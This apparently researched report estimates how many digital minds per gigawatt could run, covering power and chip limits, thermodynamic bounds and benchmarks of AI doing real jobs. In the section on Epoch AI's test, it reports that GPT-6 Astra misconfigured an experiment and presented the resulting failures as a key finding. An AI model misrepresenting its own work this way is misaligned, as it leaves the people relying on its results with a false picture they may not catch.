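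Power could limit this growth. Shiller puts world electricity at 30,000 terawatt-hours a year and assumes that AI gets 1% of it, or 34 gigawatts of continuous power. He estimates that this would cap AI computing at about 10²³ FLOP/s if chips draw 700 watts each and don't become more efficient.

AI has nearly reached that share. Its 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025 were about 0.9% of average world electricity use, but its 15 million H100-equivalents had a 16-bit peak of only about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, less than a fifth of the cap (own arithmetic). This is partly because Shiller leaves out cooling and the rest of the server, and partly because many installed chips are older than the ones he uses. He doesn't treat the cap as firm, since efficiency is improving and 1% of the world's electricity would cost under $100 billion a year, which he thinks the industry could afford.

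The number of FLOP/s per mind matters far more. He offers several benchmarks, including two of Meta's open language models, Llama-3 405B and Llama-2 7B. He counts the computation each model needs to process 100 tokens as one second of a mind's activity. The "cognitive brain" leaves out the parts that run the body and coordinate movement.

| Benchmark | FLOP/s per mind | Minds within the 10²³ cap | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
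|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Cognitive brain | 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 10 million | 100 |
| Llama-3 405B | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.2 billion | 12 million | 81 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 71 billion | 710 million | 1.4 |

The last two columns use a trillion FLOP per joule, and all three columns of counts and watts are this report's own calculations. Shiller gives 8 × 10¹⁴ for Llama-3, but his formula, two FLOP per parameter per token, produces a tenth of that.

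His headline supply figures use Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, as the benchmark. He argues that a better model of the same size, with tools and a database, could do a great deal. Such a model may be enough for a companion with a steady personality, but it's a poor stand-in for a human-equivalent mind. This choice of benchmark alone makes the count about 700 times higher than it would be using the whole brain.

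His five scenarios for computing power extend to 2050. The last column gives the number of minds that 0.1% of the computing power could run in 2035, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind.

| Scenario | Chip improvement | Yearly production | FLOP/s in 2035 | FLOP/s in 2050 | Minds in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | None | Unchanged | 10²³ | 10²³ | 100,000 |
| Rather conservative | Two doublings in 15 years | 3 times today's | 8 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 820,000 |
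| Moderate | Four doublings in 13 years | 10 times | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 million |
| Rather optimistic | Six doublings in 15 years | 25 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 19 million |
| Highly optimistic | Nine doublings in 16 years | 50 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 27 million |

"Improvement" here mostly means computation per dollar, which can rise without any gain in computation per joule, so the scenarios need a separate check on power. If energy efficiency grows 29% to 40% a year from Shiller's starting point, the moderate scenario's chips would draw roughly 90 to 200 gigawatts in 2035, and cooling and older chips would add to that. If efficiency didn't improve, the scenario's chips would need about 2,600 gigawatts, or four-fifths of the world's electricity in 2025 (own arithmetic).

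The two conservative scenarios already look too low. If the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports continued for four more years, the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s of early 2026 would reach about 7 × 10²³ by early 2030 (own arithmetic), close to Shiller's rather optimistic figure for that year.

He admits that his estimate of how much of this would go to digital minds is close to a guess. His range is 0.001% to 10%, and he considers 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible, since much of the hardware will sit idle or run tools that have no personality or goals.

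### How many digital minds people will want

Shiller's other method ignores hardware. He goes through the uses people might have for digital minds, such as virtual friends, tutors, assistants, robot pets, employees, researchers and characters in simulated worlds. For each he estimates when a workable product will appear, how many customers it could have and how quickly they will adopt it. Adding up the uses gives these totals:

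| Year | Median | Mean | High (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The means are much higher because of a few unlikely futures with vast numbers of AI workers or simulated people. The total of the high column is too extreme because it assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at once. The sum of the medians, 253 million in 2035, is probably below the true median of the total, because each use has a small chance of becoming enormous and the chance that at least one does is larger.

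These totals count relationships and jobs, not minds running at once. If one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred people as their friend, Shiller counts a hundred digital minds. He expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week. If all 253 million were active that long, about 9 million would be running at once, drawing 9 gigawatts at 1,000 watts each. With Llama-2 7B as the benchmark, they would need only 13 megawatts (own arithmetic).

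That is largely why Shiller expects demand to run out before computing power does. People have only so many hours for friends and tutors, and the number of customers can't exceed the population by much. Some people will dislike AI systems that act like people, and companies may make their products blander to avoid offending them. Much of what AI does now, such as writing code or answering questions, may never need a system with a personality and goals of its own. He also notes that chipmakers have kept up with demand for half a century.

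His exceptions are research and simulation, which could use almost any amount of computing power and might also run around the clock.

The argument is convincing for companions that run on small models, but it weakens as the minds get larger. In the moderate scenario, 253 million digital minds running nonstop in 2035 would use 0.005% of the world's AI computing power with the Llama-2 7B benchmark. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would use 3.4%, far above the 0.1% that Shiller considers plausible, although running them only six hours a week would reduce that to 0.12% (own arithmetic). For human-equivalent minds that work all day, computing power could well be the limit.

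### Whether power, chips or demand runs out first

In late 2026, demand does not limit AI computing as a whole. The brokerage Jefferies counted demand for 21.1 gigawatts of data centers in 2025 against 8.9 gigawatts in operation, according to ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026). The 8.9 gigawatts must be new capacity, since the world's data centers already draw an average of 55. Jefferies blames the supply chain for the shortfall. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle either, at least for Anthropic, judging by a case study of its expansion summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the IEA notes that companies can no longer pay for data centers entirely from their own funds, which leaves construction vulnerable to changes in investor sentiment.

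Today's chip shortage doesn't refute Shiller, because it comes from demand for AI of every kind, and he is discussing demand for AI systems with personalities and goals. Companies can be short of chips for coding agents even if few people want a digital friend.

The world has enough energy for AI, but developers have trouble getting power to particular sites. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck, yet expects supply to follow demand because energy costs little compared with the chips it powers. Developers can generate their own power, as xAI did when it opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days with gas turbines, but this is harder to do at scale. Turbines are now scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA also calculates that a site running on its own gas needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Only about a fifth of such projects in the United States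 have begun clearing land or building. Data center operators have also signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but those reactors won't supply power by next year.

Local grids are under much more strain than the world totals suggest. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports an IEA finding that, in some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more power than current peak demand. Fewer than 100 large AI projects account for 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws 1 kilowatt, those projects could run 50 million minds.

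Data center construction is also running late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that as much as half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be delayed. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, attributes the delays to shortages of equipment and labor and to slow permits.

Chips are scarce too, mainly because of memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is by a different team than AI 2027's, estimates that the lithography machines that print advanced chips could support 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI hardware by 2031. But it projects only about 370 gigawatts, partly because memory is limited.

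Finished sites with a power connection look like the tightest limit in 2026, with memory close behind. The order could easily reverse, because a developer with enough money can install gas turbines in months, but nobody can get around a worldwide memory shortage that way.

The number of minds that could run also grows more from added power than from more efficient chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the record for power every ten. At those rates, computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so more efficient chips contributed only about 1.4-fold (own arithmetic).

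Forecasts for the end of the decade differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last. The IEA thinks the bottlenecks make faster growth less likely before 2030 but sees room for it afterward. The IEA's forecast of 114 gigawatts covers every data center in the world, while Ostrovsky reports that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend holds. The 370 gigawatts in the Europe 2031 forecast would be about a tenth of the electricity that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. At 2026 efficiency and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, the IEA's figure would support at most 114 million minds and the Europe 2031 figure 370 million.

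## Minds per gigawatt near the physical limits of computing

The figure of 370 million minds in the Europe 2031 forecast is based on chips staying at their 2026 efficiency of about a trillion FLOP per joule. Much more efficient computers are physically possible. Their maximum efficiency depends on whether they use ordinary silicon transistors and whether they erase information as they compute.

### Conventional silicon

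Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient it could become in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, about 570 times a Blackwell chip's peak efficiency at that precision (own arithmetic).

Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

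energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch in each cycle, so each operation takes at least 30 switches. Real chips need many more transistors to control the arithmetic, so the model's upper limit is 3,000 switches per operation. Each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A transistor has to hold enough energy to keep random heat motion from flipping it, and today's designs turn most of that energy into heat at every switch.

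Sending a signal along a wire takes energy because the chip has to charge the wire. This energy grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it by a factor of about 50. Voltages much below 0.1 look impractical. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum, a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.

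With every input at the middle of its range, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation (own arithmetic). Current leaking through idle transistors adds very little. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction.

Operations on longer numbers take more energy. In the simplest multiplier, the number of parts grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 and 140 times that of a Blackwell chip. If efficiency grew 29% to 40% a year, chips would reach this limit 15 to 19 years after Blackwell's release in 2024 (own arithmetic). Some economic forecasts now allow for such a limit. For example, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, lets users set a limit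 on hardware efficiency.

The table converts both limits to minds (own arithmetic).

| FLOP/s per mind | Minds per gigawatt, 4 bits | Watts per mind, 4 bits | Minds per gigawatt, 16 bits | Watts per mind, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 470 billion | 0.002 | 29 billion | 0.03 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.7 billion | 0.2 | 290 million | 3.4 |
| 10¹⁷ | 47 million | 21 | 2.9 million | 340 |

A mind running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use less power than the 20-watt human brain at either 4-bit or 16-bit precision. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about 20 cents a year at 4 bits and $3 at 16 bits.

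These figures are for a chip running at peak speed with nothing else drawing power. If chips take half of a data center's power and reach 30% utilization, the number of minds per gigawatt, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, falls to about 700 million at 4-bit precision and 44 million at 16-bit. Running one mind for each of the world's 8.1 billion people would then take about 12 gigawatts at 4-bit or 184 at 16-bit (own arithmetic). The world's data centers averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025.

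The energy needed to read memory could lower the counts much further, because Ho and colleagues mainly consider the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. In current hardware, reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 trillionths of a joule. If every operation had to read a new 4-bit number from that memory, efficiency couldn't exceed 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, and a gigawatt would run only 50,000 minds (own arithmetic). Copies of one AI model can avoid most of this energy use by sharing each read.

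The estimate leaves out chips that compute inside their memory, use analog signals, send data as light, or recover the energy stored in their transistors. Any of these could exceed the silicon limit, but most would still be subject to the next limit.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together can't fall, so the number of possible states of the surroundings must at least double.

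Physicists measure this as entropy, k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling W adds k ln 2. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T adds Q ÷ T, so the heat must satisfy:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which omits the factor of ln 2. Sandberg uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for body temperature, where the correct figure is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹. He estimates that the brain's power allows 20 million erasures a second for each synapse, but with the correct figure this falls to about 8 million.

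One FLOP usually requires many erasures, because ordinary circuits lose information at almost every step. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the output doesn't show which. A multiplier contains dozens of such gates.

A circuit that lost no information in its intermediate steps would need far fewer erasures. According to DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs at most 16 erasures, one for each bit of input. The table compares this figure with the middle and top of Ho and colleagues' range for switches per operation, assuming each switch erases one bit (own arithmetic).

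| Erasures per FLOP | FLOP per joule | Minds per gigawatt at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Watts per mind | Minds per gigawatt at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 350 trillion | 0.000003 | 3.5 trillion |
| 16 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 22 trillion | 0.00005 | 220 billion |
| 300 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 trillion | 0.0009 | 12 billion |
| 3,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 120 billion | 0.009 | 1.2 billion |

The silicon limit is much lower than the 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule in the row for 300 erasures, partly because a transistor that holds its state reliably uses about 60 times the Landauer minimum at each switch. That reduces the figure to 1.9 × 10¹⁶. Charging the wires and uncertainty in the inputs account for the remaining factor of four (own arithmetic).

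Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and Sandberg notes that cryogenically cooled computers could do much better than the brain. On Earth, cooling wouldn't raise the number of minds per gigawatt, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cold computer saved. Lower temperatures would help where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space. At about 3 kelvin, a joule there could erase 100 times as many bits as at room temperature.

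The same limit also sets a minimum for the count. Carlsmith's energy-based bound of 10²¹ FLOP/s starts from the most that a brain can erase on 20 watts at body temperature, about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a mind needed all of those erasures, a machine at the Landauer limit could perform them on the same 20 watts, so a gigawatt would run 50 million minds, as many as the biological brains it could power. A higher estimate of the brain's computation couldn't lower the count further, because the brain doesn't have the energy for more erasures.

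This minimum doesn't apply to emulations, because a digital simulation can take far more operations than the thing it simulates. At level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which tracks the concentrations of small molecules, an emulation needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 16 erasures per FLOP, a gigawatt could run only about 2,200 of them, even on a perfect machine (own arithmetic).

### Whether the brain is already near its limit

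Few of the physicists who have looked at the question think the brain uses energy anywhere near this efficiently. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects estimates based on Landauer's principle to greatly overstate the brain's computation, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. Jess Riedel similarly says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for such a simple message. Both allow that some biology is very efficient. Ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, according to research that Carlsmith quotes.

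The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. That would put the limit at 50 trillion minds per gigawatt. Jacob Cannell replied that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the efficiency limit for a machine of its size, which implies at most about 500 million minds per gigawatt (own arithmetic).

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) starts with the energy needed to make a bit reliable. A bit that carries only the Landauer minimum of energy is wrong almost half the time, and lowering the error rate to 1% takes about five times as much energy. Cannell then treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses at least one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. At ten bits a second, all of the brain's wiring would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

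For synapses, Cannell assumes that each signal does the work of an 8-bit multiplication, carried out with a flow of charged particles. The number of particles fluctuates at random by roughly its square root, so telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit value takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. He uses 100,000, which requires around 10⁻¹⁵ joules per signal and adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Karlheinz Meier estimates that the brain actually uses about ten times as much energy per signal.

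Cannell's minimum power for wires and synapses together is 0.2 to 2 watts, or 500 million to 5 billion minds per gigawatt. The silicon limit at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives a similar range, 290 million to 4.7 billion (own arithmetic). The agreement suggests that he is roughly right about machines that discard the energy of every signal, as both brains and ordinary chips do. He also calculates that the energy per thought doesn't depend on speed, so a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster than a brain would draw 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts.

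Cannell's argument depends on communication using a lot of energy, and there is good evidence that it does. In Levy and Calvert's 2021 study, the cortex uses 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 for computation. A gigawatt could run about 280 million cortexes on a machine that matched the cortex's efficiency at both, or 10 billion if communication took no energy (own arithmetic). The imbalance is much greater in chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, human axons may already be at or close to the physical limit on how small they can get.

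Moving data takes a lot of energy in practice, but DaemonicSigil points out that no law of physics sets a minimum. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine that stops the drive could recover the energy used to set it moving. Similarly, a bit can hold a lot of energy to stay reliable while it is in use, but the machine has to lose only kT ln 2 of it when it erases the bit. By this reasoning, an 8-bit multiplication needs at most 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 19,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

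Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and he conceded the main point by agreeing that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Both figures could be right, because Yudkowsky's is based on what thermodynamics allows and Cannell's on what engineers now know how to build.

Other critics doubted that Cannell's limit holds even for conventional machines. One commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* noted that a single signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell must then use energy to pump back. Cannell replied that the synapse needs many particles because it performs a fairly precise analog calculation and stores and updates its own strength.

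That reply depends on the 8-bit assumption. If a synapse has only about 26 distinguishable strengths, as in the estimate Olin-Ammentorp uses, about 700 particles (26²) would be enough, roughly 1/150 of the number Cannell assumes (own arithmetic). Cannell argues that a minority of very precise synapses would still account for most of the energy. If he is right, the limit depends on how many such synapses there are.

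The wire model fared worst. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes a contest to check Cannell's claims. One winner calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second while losing about 0.9 watts as heat. This works out to around 0.06 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, well below Cannell's lower bound of about 10. Ege Erdil, who also worked on the silicon estimate, had suggested testing the bound on a cable.

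Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained what was wrong with the tiles. On a short wire in a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length at almost the same moment, so there is no chain of separate bits to copy and erase. Today's wires use so much energy mainly because they run at the voltage that transistors need, around half a volt. A signal of less than a thousandth of a volt would be readable. Because the energy scales with the square of the voltage, wires could use about a million times less energy if engineers find a switch that works at such low voltages.

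Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk supporting Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical" of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He called himself a layman and awarded the prizes for new technical arguments, so his verdict shouldn't settle the matter, but the cable example is hard to answer. Cannell's range of 500 million to 5 billion minds per gigawatt is best read as a forecast for machines with familiar designs.

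The dispute has little bearing on whether human-level machines would be affordable. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of the time would need 1 kilowatt per brain-sized agent, or a million agents per gigawatt, provided that 1,000 agents share one set of weights. He later used 20 kilowatts per agent, or 50,000 per gigawatt. Even 20 kilowatts costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic).

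### Reversible computing

Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for an operation that a machine can run backward. For example, a gate can take in two bits and output the first one unchanged, along with a bit that shows whether the two were different. Both inputs can be worked out from the outputs, so the gate has erased no information. Reversible two-bit gates can't perform every computation, but a circuit for any computation can be built from a three-bit version, which flips its third bit only when the first two are both 1.

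Intermediate results pile up during a reversible computation, and erasing them would use as much energy as before. To avoid erasing them, a reversible computer copies out its answer and then runs the whole calculation in reverse, which returns its working memory to the starting state. This takes extra time and memory.

The electronics also have to avoid wasting energy. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to the power supply and later drains the wire, losing the stored energy as heat. A reversible chip raises the wire's voltage gradually and then returns most of the charge to the supply. Doubling the time this takes roughly halves the loss.

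Reversible computing has no fixed ceiling on minds per gigawatt because its circuits use less energy per operation the more slowly they run. If each step takes ten times as long and uses a tenth of the energy, a gigawatt can power ten times as many operations per second. But each circuit performs only a tenth as many operations per second, so the machine needs 100 times as many circuits (own arithmetic). The supply of hardware would limit the number of minds long before energy did, and current leaking through all those transistors would eventually cancel the energy savings.

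A machine that erased one bit for every thousand operations could run up to 3.5 × 10¹⁷ minds per gigawatt at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Sandberg instead estimates how much information a brain loses as its activity unfolds. In one simple model of neurons, it loses about one bit per spike, or 10¹¹ bits a second for the whole brain. At that rate, the Landauer limit allows 3.5 × 10¹⁸ minds per gigawatt (own arithmetic). Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and a reversible machine could exceed it for as long as it had room to store the lost bits.

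Nobody is close to building such a machine. The main obstacles, according to Cannell, are that errors build up, because a reversible computer can't clear away noise at each step as ordinary chips do, and that correcting them means erasing bits. Sandberg also mentions the energy needed for error correction, and expects computing to stay energy-intensive unless the machines are extremely slow and cold. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because these would require a substantial redesign of the hardware, partly to keep signals from arriving at different times.

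In 2023 Cannell described the field of reversible computing as essentially one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Frank has since joined a startup, Vaire Computing, which by 2025 was working on test chips that recover part of the energy their circuits use. The Blackwell, Rubin and Google chips behind the counts for 2026 are all conventional. The silicon limit will remain the relevant one for at least the next several years.

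### Bostrom's star-powered computer

The best-known count for very advanced hardware is modest per gigawatt. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom estimated how many simulated people a civilization could support with the full output of its stars. He used an estimate that a computer built with molecular nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he assumed that each mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, one star could support 10²⁵ minds.

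Dividing the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts among 10²⁵ minds would give each one 38 watts, so a gigawatt would run about 26 million. At 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind, the implied efficiency is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly half of what Ho and colleagues expect from ordinary silicon at 4 bits. The count per gigawatt is low because 10¹⁷ is at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At 10¹⁵, a gigawatt would run 2.6 billion minds (own arithmetic).

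Bostrom's total is about 260 times Sharma's figure for a star, which assumes 2026 chips. But it is only about half the number of biological brains the same star could power at 20 watts each.

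## Whether a running AI does a person's job

All of these counts estimate how many AI systems a gigawatt could run, or how many tokens those systems could write, and then equate that with some number of people. How much work gets done also depends on how good the output is, how fast each system works and how well the efforts of many systems combine. These factors matter most for the two counts based on today's models, which are about 10 million digital workers per gigawatt and the 33 to 171 million frontier agents that could run on memory shipped through 2027.

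### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined measure of benchmark results.

An earlier round in October used 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Mike Mantell and Elliot Stewart write in Epoch AI's newsletter that each model got about the same background information as a new hire, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI scored the output against the requirements it sets for employees, and only a score of 100% would make a task safe to automate.

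The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but that doesn't make either of them equivalent to 65% of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes would be hard for a reviewer to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Other mistakes were obvious, such as a chart by Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to read easily.

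The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and other employers may be less demanding. Still, few benchmarks come this close to testing whether a model could replace a colleague.

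A partly correct result may not save any time. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article in February. After two rounds of feedback totaling about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI does better on freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index, created by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, contains 240 real projects, including 3D models, videos, architectural renderings and data analysis. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, according to United Nations University. Human evaluators compare each AI's result with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's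 work is at least as good.

*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported the first results in October 2025. The best agent, from the Chinese company Manus, reached 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

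The best rate therefore rose more than 16-fold in about a year, while the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. On this kind of work, better models added more useful labor than new chips did. That can't happen again, because the rate can rise only another 2.4-fold before reaching 100% (own arithmetic).

Counting projects may also overstate how much paid work AI can do. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Manus earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. Its six successful projects paid an average of about $290, compared with $600 for the whole set (own arithmetic).

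A model can score 41.3% on this index and still fail Epoch AI's test, because an employer must be able to rely on nearly all of an employee's work. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

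### From attempts to finished work

A success rate can be used to turn a count of AI workers into an estimate of the human labor they save. Suppose that a gigawatt's 10 million digital workers each attempt one task a day, and that each task would take a person the whole day. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives success rates for APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in law, banking and consulting. Fable 5 passes 41% to 48% of them on the first try, depending on the field, or about 45% on average. If a person needs 24 minutes to check each result, or 5% of an eight-hour day, the count becomes (own arithmetic):

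- Finished tasks: 10 million × 45% = 4.5 million
- People needed for checking: 10 million × 5% = 500,000
- Net labor: 4 million workers per gigawatt, at 250 watts each

If every attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, four tries at each task would finish 91% of the tasks. Retrying still wouldn't change the net figure, because each try would finish 0.45 tasks on average. In practice, Fable 5 tends to fail the same tasks again, and its four runs together solved only 246 of the 480 tasks (51%).

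Retrying each failure up to three times would therefore take about 2.6 attempts per task, and 10 million attempts would finish only about 2 million tasks. Checking the results would take 500,000 people, so the gigawatt would replace a net 1.5 million workers, at about 670 watts each. Handing the failures to a person after the first try would be better (own arithmetic).

An agent saves labor only if its success rate is higher than the share of the task's time that checking takes. At the 2025 success rate of 2.5%, a client had to check a 28.9-hour freelance project in less than 43 minutes to save labor. At 41.3%, the limit is almost 12 hours (own arithmetic). Checking takes a person very little time if software can do it, for example by running a program's tests.

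This discount is meant for an ordinary mix of work. Epoch AI's original count covers only tasks that AI can already do, so AI's success rate on them should be higher and the discount smaller.

### Ten times the speed or ten times the number

One agent working at ten times human speed can do as much in a day as ten agents working at human speed. If there are ten unrelated tasks that would each take a person eight hours, the ten agents finish all of them after eight hours, while the fast agent finishes one every 48 minutes. If there is a single eight-hour task in which each step depends on the one before, the fast agent finishes it in 48 minutes, but the ten slower agents still need eight hours because they can't divide the work.

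The fast agent loses some of its advantage when it has to wait for something else. If two of the eight hours go to waiting for an experiment to run, the agent needs 2.6 hours, which makes it only about three times as fast as a person (own arithmetic).

Running a model faster also takes more energy per token, because batches are smaller and the energy used to read the weights is split among fewer users. In the MLCommons results for Rubin, making each user's text arrive five times faster cut total output about 61-fold. A lightly loaded system draws less power, but surely not 61 times less.

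Smaller increases in speed may take much less energy. Anthropic will run Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for double the price per token. Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a very good deal in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If the energy per token also doubles, a gigawatt that could run 10 million agents at normal speed could run 2 million fast ones, which together would do as much work as 5 million at normal speed (own arithmetic). But price is only a loose guide to energy use, since Anthropic can charge more to customers who are in a hurry.

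An AI that writes quickly can still work slowly. In February, when Ho asked Claude to copy an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack, it scrolled down the page and read the text one screenshot at a time.

### Whether millions of researchers can work together

Ten agents can answer ten customers without coordinating. Research is harder to divide, and Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this could limit what millions of automated researchers achieve. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time and then combine their results.

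Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". An example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model, whichever of two quantities is smaller sets the effective amount of research:

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can be used at once)

Standard growth models leave out the second quantity. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell's counterexample is doubling a robot factory's productivity. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers couldn't do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

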